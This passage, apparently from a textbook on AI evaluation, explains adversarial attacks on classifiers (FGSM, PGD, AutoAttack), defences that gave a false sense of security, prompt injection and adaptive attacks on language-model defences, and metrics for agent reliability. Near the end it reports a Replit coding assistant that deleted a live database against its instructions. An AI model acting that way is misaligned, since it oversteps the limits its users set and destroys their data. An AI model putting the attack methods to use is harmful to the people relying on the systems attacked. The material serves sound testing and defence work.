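During training, a computer adjusts the network's weights to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

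x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the largest change allowed to any value. The attack works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and calculate the loss.
2. Calculate the gradient ∇ₓL, which shows how the loss responds to each value in the image.
3. Raise each value by ε if its gradient is positive and lower it by ε if its gradient is negative.
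4. Run the network on the new image and check whether the answer is now wrong.

Near the original photograph, where a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the two-pixel network whose safety the solver proved has an output of 2a − b − 0.48, so the most harmful change lowers a and raises b by ε each. With ε = 0.1, the output falls to 0.02, the minimum the solver found, and the network still detects a pedestrian. With ε = 0.11, the output is 0.78 − 0.31 − 0.48 = −0.01, and the network misses the pedestrian.

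One large step works well only if the gradient keeps roughly the same signs along the way. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection, Π, moves any value outside the limit to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, the limit is 8 and the step size is 2. The attack can move the value anywhere from 92 to 108. If the value has reached 107, a step up would take it to 109, so the projection moves it to 108. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points within the limit, because a search that gets stuck from one may succeed from another.

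Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to test networks and for *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from attacked images. They then attacked one of the resulting networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, allowing each colour value to change by 8 steps out of 255:

| Attack | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
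| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

### What a robust-accuracy figure means

A network's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within the limit. Each figure in the table is only an upper bound on this share, because when an attack fails on an image, a stronger one might still succeed. Adding another attack can lower the bound but never raise it.

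Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists one network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so the true value must lie between them. This network's accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. The range between the bounds is usually much wider, especially if the developers did not train the network to make proofs easier.

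Upper bounds give testers an incentive to put less effort into the attack, because a weaker attack makes the network look better. An attack can also be weak by accident. Suppose a network's score for the right answer is 1 higher than for the wrong one. Multiplying all final scores by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, but the wrong answer's probability is now about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss also becomes zero, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to move in and the network appears perfectly robust.

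This has happened with a published model. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that nearly all of its gradient values were zero. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD work far better.

### The broken defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on making the gradients useless to an attacker. Some used operations without a usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of calculation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers got around these obstacles and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues held up, with 47% accuracy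 under attack.

One defence rounds an image's colour values before the image enters the network. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which stops gradient-based attacks such as FGSM and PGD. But the rounded image is nearly the same as the original, so an attacker can get around the defence by calculating the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is not working properly:

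- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- Attackers who cannot see inside the network do better than those who can.
- Random search finds failures that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger limit does not increase the success rate.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit at all.

The last sign is especially informative, because an attacker with no limit on changes can replace the whole photograph. But a test can be weak without showing any of these signs. Other researchers began to treat the list of signs as sufficient, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it does not cover every case.

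The main response was *adaptive evaluation*, in which testers use full knowledge of how a defence works to design an attack specifically for it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test.

These tests were often still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose 13 recent defences and got past all of them using well-known tools. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked against all 13. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it for the new one.

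### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein automated as much of the work as they could. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- The first is a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls.
- The second does the same with a loss that scaling cannot distort. In its simplest form, this loss is the best wrong score minus the right score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 4 and 1, where 5 belongs to the right answer, it is (4 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −0.25.
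- The third looks for the smallest change that alters the decision.
- The fourth uses no gradients and simply tries up to 5,000 changes per image.

AutoAttack's developers used it to retest more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower. They proposed the tool as a minimum test for new defences rather than a final one. Researchers still treat it as the standard test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable.

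RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that it accepts only networks with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop that runs for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable on the rest. It therefore excludes randomised smoothing. Anybody may submit a stronger attack, and the ranking uses the lowest accuracy known. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 list included these entries:

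| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Second place (MeanSparse) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Network with ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list is much more accurate under attack than the one by Mądry and colleagues, which is listed at 44.04%. But it still fails on more than a quarter of the images under changes that are hard to see. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the best entry reaches 42.66%. MeanSparse would rank first on the CIFAR-10 list if the ranking used only AutoAttack, but an attack suited to its design moved it to second place.

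All these figures define a small change by limiting how much each colour value can change. A network trained for that limit may still fail if an attacker changes a few values a lot. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that first checks for useless gradients, then tests networks under several definitions of a small change.

### Would a test under the ISO draft be strong enough?

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 has two sentences on measuring adversarial robustness. It suggests calculating the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, and names FGSM and PGD among the methods testers can use. Elsewhere, it gives adversarial examples as one way to measure a drop in performance.

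Under the draft, a supplier can test with either FGSM or 20-step PGD, and the choice can change the result. If the supplier sets a maximum accuracy drop of 35 percentage points, the network of Mądry and colleagues passes with FGSM, which lowers accuracy by 31.2 points, but fails with 20-step PGD, which lowers it by 41.5 points.

A test that follows the draft could fall well short of research practice. The draft sets no minimum number of steps or restarts, and it requires neither an attack that works without gradients nor one adapted to the defence. The supplier also need not show that the attack was strong, so a network whose gradients are useless to an attacker could get an excellent result without being robust.

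ISO could fix part of this by requiring a varied set of attacks at least as strong as AutoAttack. Adaptive evaluation is harder to put into a standard, and RobustBench describes it as impossible to standardise by definition. A standard could still require an adaptive evaluation and specify what the report must contain, such as what the attackers knew, how long they worked, what they tried and whether they were independent of the developers.

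ISO's 2021 overview, TR 24029-1, suggests another safeguard, which is to have the system signal a problem when it meets an input pattern that testing has linked to an error of this kind. That may stop a repeat of a known attack, but an attacker can look for a new pattern. Tramèr and colleagues also defeated defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

### Do these tests matter without an attacker?

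Tamponi and colleagues think the importance of adversarial robustness depends on what a system is used for. Their view is supported by the fact that random noise from a worn sensor is extremely unlikely to produce the one combination of changes that an attacker would choose. The ISO draft, however, classes adversarial robustness as part of in-domain robustness, which makes it sound relevant to every system.

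Robustness to attack also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with a matching architecture. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit on changes to each colour value as above, the gap was 7.9 points for the robust models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture.

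A rough calculation shows when robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of unaltered images right. Suppose it gets every attacked image wrong and all errors do equal harm. RobustBench's leading network would then make fewer errors overall only if attackers altered more than about 7% of the images. For a camera on a factory line, the ordinary model is clearly better. A bank that screens cheques might choose the robust network, because a successful attack costs it much more than an ordinary mistake.

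Croce and colleagues disagree and call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". They cite research linking it to better transfer to new tasks, networks that are easier to interpret, and robustness to changes not included in training. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that if an invisible change can make a network classify one object as another, the network has not learned the underlying concept, even if it does well on ordinary photographs.

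These are good reasons to run the attacks as a diagnostic, but the attacks are not necessary for a system that will never meet such inputs. If nobody has a motive to attack the system, its developer should spend most of the testing budget on fog, dirt and unusual lighting, and should not reject a more accurate network because it does poorly under PGD. But the developer should have to justify the claim that there is no attacker, since people who submit insurance claims or job applications, for example, may gain a lot from a wrong answer.

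### Attacks beyond altered images

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025) covers a much wider range of attacks. It separates predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, and sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The examples in the table are invented.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
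| Evasion | Alters an input to a finished system | Stickers make a road sign unreadable to a car |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model | A spammer labels spam as harmless |
| Privacy attack | Extracts information about the data or the model | A rival works out whose records a hospital used |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a component that others will use | A downloaded model contains a hidden fault |
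| Direct prompting | Writes prompts that get around a model's restrictions | A user obtains advice that the model should refuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in material the model will read | A web page redirects an assistant's purchase |

Robust accuracy measures only resistance to evasion, so even a perfect score would give no information about the other five rows. NIST identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as mitigations for evasion that have proved resilient. Each lowers ordinary accuracy, takes more computing time or does both. NIST also warns that mitigations have theoretical limits, so an organisation has to manage the remaining risk by other means.

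### Language models and red teaming

Testers of language models have no agreed equivalent of ε. An attacker can rewrite a prompt completely and still ask for the same thing, so testers usually report the share of attacks that succeed. That figure, like robust accuracy, depends on the attacker's skill.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defences for language models with attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In January 2025, the AI safety institute at NIST reported a similar gap for an agent that reads untrusted material. The strongest existing attack in a public test suite succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one succeeded in 81%.

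An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A system with a 1% attack success rate therefore has little protection if it lets people keep trying.

Fixed test suites miss many failures, so developers also use red teams to attack a system, often using software. ISO/IEC has not yet published its part on red teaming, but NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) offers guidance. It distinguishes teams of experts, members of the public, mixtures of the two, and people working with AI. NIST recommends teams with varied backgrounds because the quality of the results depends on who takes part. It also asks organisations to analyse the findings further before basing decisions on them.

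If a red team finds a failure, it has shown that the failure is possible, and the developer can try to fix it. If it finds none, the system may be strong, or the team may have lacked time, access to the model's internals or experience with that kind of defence. The 3/n rule does not apply to red-team attacks, because they are neither independent nor a sample of normal use, so 500 failed attacks do not support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.6%.

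## How is the reliability of language models and agents tested?

Most people who use a language model aren't trying to break it, so its failure rate in ordinary work matters more to them than a red team's results. For example, an airline might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can word a correct reply in thousands of ways, so a tester can't compare it with one stored text. It may grant a request one day and refuse the same request the next. The booking system may time out halfway through a request. Some mistakes also do far more harm than others, and refunding the wrong person is much worse than writing a clumsy sentence.

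Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, the steps are independent and it can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task only 82% of the time. Adding a second agent to check the work helps less when both agents tend to miss the same errors. If two agents each miss 5% of errors independently, both miss only 0.25%. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so the share that both miss could be much closer to 5%.

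### Who grades the answer?

Testers can avoid the problem of many right answers by checking a specific result instead of the full text. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two benchmarks that do this. GAIA's questions require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, but each answer is a short fact that a computer can match against a stored one. τ-bench simulates customer service and compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so the agent can word its replies in any way as long as it makes the right changes, for example to a customer's booking.

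A check of the final state can miss a flawed process. If an agent refunds the right amount without verifying the caller's identity, the database is correct, but an impostor could get a refund the same way. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success when an agent that lacks the information to decide hands over to a person.

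Testers often use another language model as a judge to grade free text or a full record of an agent's actions. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot replies was better in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement. Some things are harder to judge than preferences. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recent models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). No single agreement figure applies to all model grading, so testers need to check the judge against people on their own task.

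Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false flags when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of conversations, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 6.7% of all conversations, and nearly three-quarters of the flags will be false. People should therefore check a sample of the flagged conversations before reporting a violation rate, and a sample of the others to estimate how many violations the judge missed.

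### One success or five in a row

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two similar-looking ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each run, independently, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent succeeds on 90% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999%, but the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is only 59%. Pass@k is the right measure when somebody can recognise a good result and discard the others, such as a programmer with an automatic test for the code. An airline whose agent issues refunds can't choose among several attempts, so it needs pass^k.

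With a limited number of runs, testers can estimate pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs, by calculating the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

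Rabanser and colleagues measure *outcome consistency* as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A success rate of 90% gives 0.64, and a rate of 50% gives 0. An agent that always fails scores the maximum of 1, because the measure describes how repeatable the results are, not how good they are.

The table compares two invented agents on ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task.

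| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| Pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.04 |

An ordinary benchmark would give these agents the same score. But Agent A's owner can send the four difficult kinds of task to a person and leave the rest to the agent. This wouldn't work for Agent B, because no kind of task is safe to give it.

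Real agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5, a 2025 model, performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed six times in a row on about 34% of all the tasks. The figure would be 1.6% if every task had that same 50% chance.

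Consistency scores also depend on the number of runs, so they are comparable only if the testers used the same number. With K runs, an agent with success rate p on a task scores (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K on average, because chance makes results look more uniform than they are. With five runs, an agent with a 50% success rate scores 0.20 on average instead of 0, and one with a 90% rate scores 0.71 instead of 0.64.

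### Twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial equipment, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into 12 metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What the tester calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the runs are in how often they use each type of action |
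| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequences of actions are |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and tools, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
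| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that have one |

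The two metrics for actions can give very different scores. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, then searches, edits, reads and tests in the next. The mix of actions is identical, so the score for the mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of a possible four, so the score for order is 0.5.

Good calibration doesn't help users decide which results to check unless the agent also discriminates, meaning that it states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. The first always states 70% confidence, so its calibration is perfect, but users can't tell which results are more likely to be wrong. The second states 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed. Its calibration score is only 0.875, yet a user who checks every result with confidence below 50% will catch every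 failure. The Brier score, which reflects both properties, is 0.79 for the first agent and 0.97 for the second, on a scale where higher is better.

The robustness scores are ratios, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when users phrase their requests differently, prompt robustness is 0.9. Like a drop in accuracy, the ratio reflects only the net change, so new successes can offset new failures.

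The harm severity score is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Combined safety is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 10% of tasks therefore scores 0.975, the same as one with high-severity violations in 2.5% of tasks. This treats four minor violations, such as misfiled documents, as equivalent to one severe violation, such as a deleted database, which few companies would do. Rabanser and colleagues therefore exclude safety from the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, and recommend treating safety as a separate hard constraint.

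Like ISO/IEC 25059, this scheme treats robustness as part of reliability, but it has no equivalent of the stated period in the engineering definition. Rabanser and colleagues call the scheme a working measure because there is no agreement yet on what counts as an agent's failure or what its operational profile is.

### How the study tested 15 models

The study covered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench airline tasks five times. Where the model supported it, the researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks words, to zero. Some variation remains at zero, partly because of rounding in the processors.

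For the prompt tests, GPT-4o paraphrased each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors. As in any invariance test, the paraphrases must preserve the meaning. One published example, in a different style from the paraphrases used for the main results, changed a passenger's "3 checked bags" to three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage. If the agent then books no checked bags, the test is arguably at fault.

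Environment tests changed the format of data without changing its content. A field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", for example, and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

*Fault injection* makes tools fail on purpose. The test software interfered with 20% of calls, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors, refusals for too many requests and lost connections. In the published pseudocode, however, the software then retries the call up to three times by itself, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that fail for good is therefore

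0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021, or 2.1%.

An agent that makes ten calls has an 81% chance of encountering no faults, so a high score on this test is weaker evidence of robustness than one would expect from the 20% figure.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers chose this method because ordinary customers can use it too, whereas many alternatives require access to the model's internals or labelled data. GPT-4o also judged safety by checking the record of each run against rules such as not refunding more than the customer paid.

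### What the study found

Overall reliability improved only slightly over about two years of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where agents have to deal with the open web.

Outcome consistency was low in all the models. Agents tended to take similar types of action from run to run but in different orders, and their use of computing resources was hard to predict, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

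Most models handled faults and altered data formats well, but they differed in how well they handled paraphrased instructions. On GAIA, several lost considerable accuracy when the wording changed. A slight misreading there can lead the agent to run an entirely different search, whereas it does less damage on τ-bench because the set of valid actions is narrow.

Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved from a poor start. For most models on τ-bench, keeping only the most confident answers would have worked no better than keeping answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 expressed confidence that was even modestly useful for choosing which answers to keep.

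Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. An accuracy score based on the final database would not have shown which rule an agent broke.

These results should be read with some caution. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they used only two benchmarks, each with a single *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step), and that the safety results depend on a model's judgement. They add that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. An earlier preprint contained an error in calculating outcome consistency, so readers should use the conference version.

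The consistency formula may explain part of the disappointing trend. If a model improves from solving each task 10% of the time to 50% of the time, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, although users would prefer the improved model. The formula could also help explain why small models look consistent, since some may fail every time. Reporting pass^k next to consistency would distinguish models that consistently succeed from those that consistently fail.

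### Wrong answer keys

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Some had wrong answers and others had ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 tasks than on the full set, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent.

Errors in the answer key lower predictability scores because confident, correct answers are marked wrong. Suppose an agent solves every task and always reports 95% confidence. With a perfect key, its measured accuracy is 100% and its calibration gap is five percentage points. If a fifth of the key's answers are wrong, its measured accuracy falls to 80% and the gap grows to 15 points, so a slightly underconfident agent looks overconfident. Its consistency score doesn't change, because the same tasks are marked wrong every time. The study likewise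 found no dependable improvement in consistency on the corrected tasks.

Removing the bad tasks shrank the benchmark by almost half. Correcting their answers and instructions would keep more data but require experts' time.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They consider this irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

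An agent's average accuracy determines only a range for its pass^k, the chance that it solves a task in all k attempts. For a given accuracy, pass^k is highest if the agent always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest, and lowest if it has the same chance of success on every task.

| Accuracy | Pass^5 | Pass^100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8–60% | 0–60% |
| 90% | 59–90% | 0–90% |
| 99% | 95–99% | 37–99% |

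At 99% accuracy, five runs of the same task add little information to the accuracy figure. But if the airline's agent handles each kind of request 100 times a day, the same accuracy could mean that it handles nearly every kind without an error that day, or only a third of them. As systems become more capable, separate reliability measurements can become unnecessary for modest requirements long before they do for strict ones. Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the remaining failures are.

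The measures aren't fully independent of capability, although the paper presents them that way. An agent that gives its true success rate as its confidence on every task, but can't tell which tasks it will fail, gets a Brier score of 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Comparisons of strong and weak models should therefore include discrimination as well.

Higher consistency scores aren't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and an agent that can vary its steps may get around an obstacle that would stop a rigid one. How much reliability a user needs depends on who acts on the output. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can save work for a programmer who reviews its suggestions, but an unattended agent with the same error rate passes its mistakes directly to customers.

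The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, so the scores don't cover later systems such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. This suggests that the models' reliability still needs attention, but it doesn't show whether they are more consistent than their predecessors.

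### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It is the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. This differs from how long the agent can run, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

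The method has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted to the results. At p = 50% the left side is 0, so the horizon is the time at which β × log₂(t) equals α. At p = 80% the left side is log(4), or about 1.39, which shortens the horizon by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/β.

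For GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.56. Continuing the same curve gives the last two rows of the table:

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (extrapolated) |

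The extrapolated rows show how quickly the horizon shrinks, but their exact values are very uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The curve's shape is also uncertain at this end. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A small change in the required success rate can therefore change the horizon a lot within that range, which includes GPT-5's horizons at 80% and 90%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a best guess that 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, with a plausible range of 0% to 50%.

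Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the task suite contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in an update whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

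The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts per task, and that experts estimated the time for 29% of tasks because there was no usable measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts would lengthen the models' horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

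A horizon does not transfer directly to other work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic grading, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when graders assessed their work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation and from differences in what each company measured. Even so, an 80% horizon of two hours does not guarantee that an agent will complete 80% of two-hour office tasks.

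### What NIST recommends

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices for benchmark tests "are only beginning to emerge". It announced a voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, on which NIST took comments until 31 March 2026. The draft covers three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

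NIST's draft AI 800-2 says evaluators should document their settings, including the number of trials per question, and check the test for bugs. It also covers statistical uncertainty, results for individual questions and suitably qualified claims, and it suggests releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. But it concentrates on capability and treats repeated trials mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective and repeated runs a basic requirement.

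Agents that act without supervision need to be tested several times on each task, because one run per task can't distinguish Agent A from Agent B. For a cheap comparison of two models' general knowledge, asking many questions once each may be a better use of the money.

NIST's companion report, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from *generalised accuracy*, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ and need different calculations. Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty due to the model's randomness, but they can't show how the model would do on questions outside the benchmark.

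Suppose an agent always solves a third of the tasks in a population, never solves another third and solves the remaining third half the time. The standard errors of its measured accuracy are then:

| Test | For these tasks only | For similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 2.9 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 1.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |

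The test designs in the last two rows both use 500 runs. Running new tasks gives a better estimate of general accuracy, but only repeated runs of the same task measure consistency. A developer who needs both has to run many tasks several times each.

AI 800-3 recommends considering *generalised linear mixed models*, which estimate these sources of variation together. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question,

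and the difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. As Executive Gov points out in its summary, these advantages depend on specifying the statistical model correctly. A bell curve would fit poorly, for instance, if most questions were either trivial or impossible.

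The difficulty estimates can also help find questions whose answer key may be wrong, such as those that strong models keep failing but weak ones get right, so a person can check them.

Neither NIST document is a complete guide to testing agents. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agents from the scope of its own best-practice document, though it considered many of the practices relevant to them. For agent reliability, scaffolds and the isolated environments in which agents run, it referred readers to other sources, including AI 800-2, a METR protocol and the work of Rabanser and colleagues.

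## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in use?

An AI system can pass a well-run test and still fail in use. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against its instructions, although its developer had judged it capable in internal assessments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the difference between test results before release and performance in the real world the "evaluation gap". The gap has several causes, which need different remedies.

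### The same recipe, new photographs

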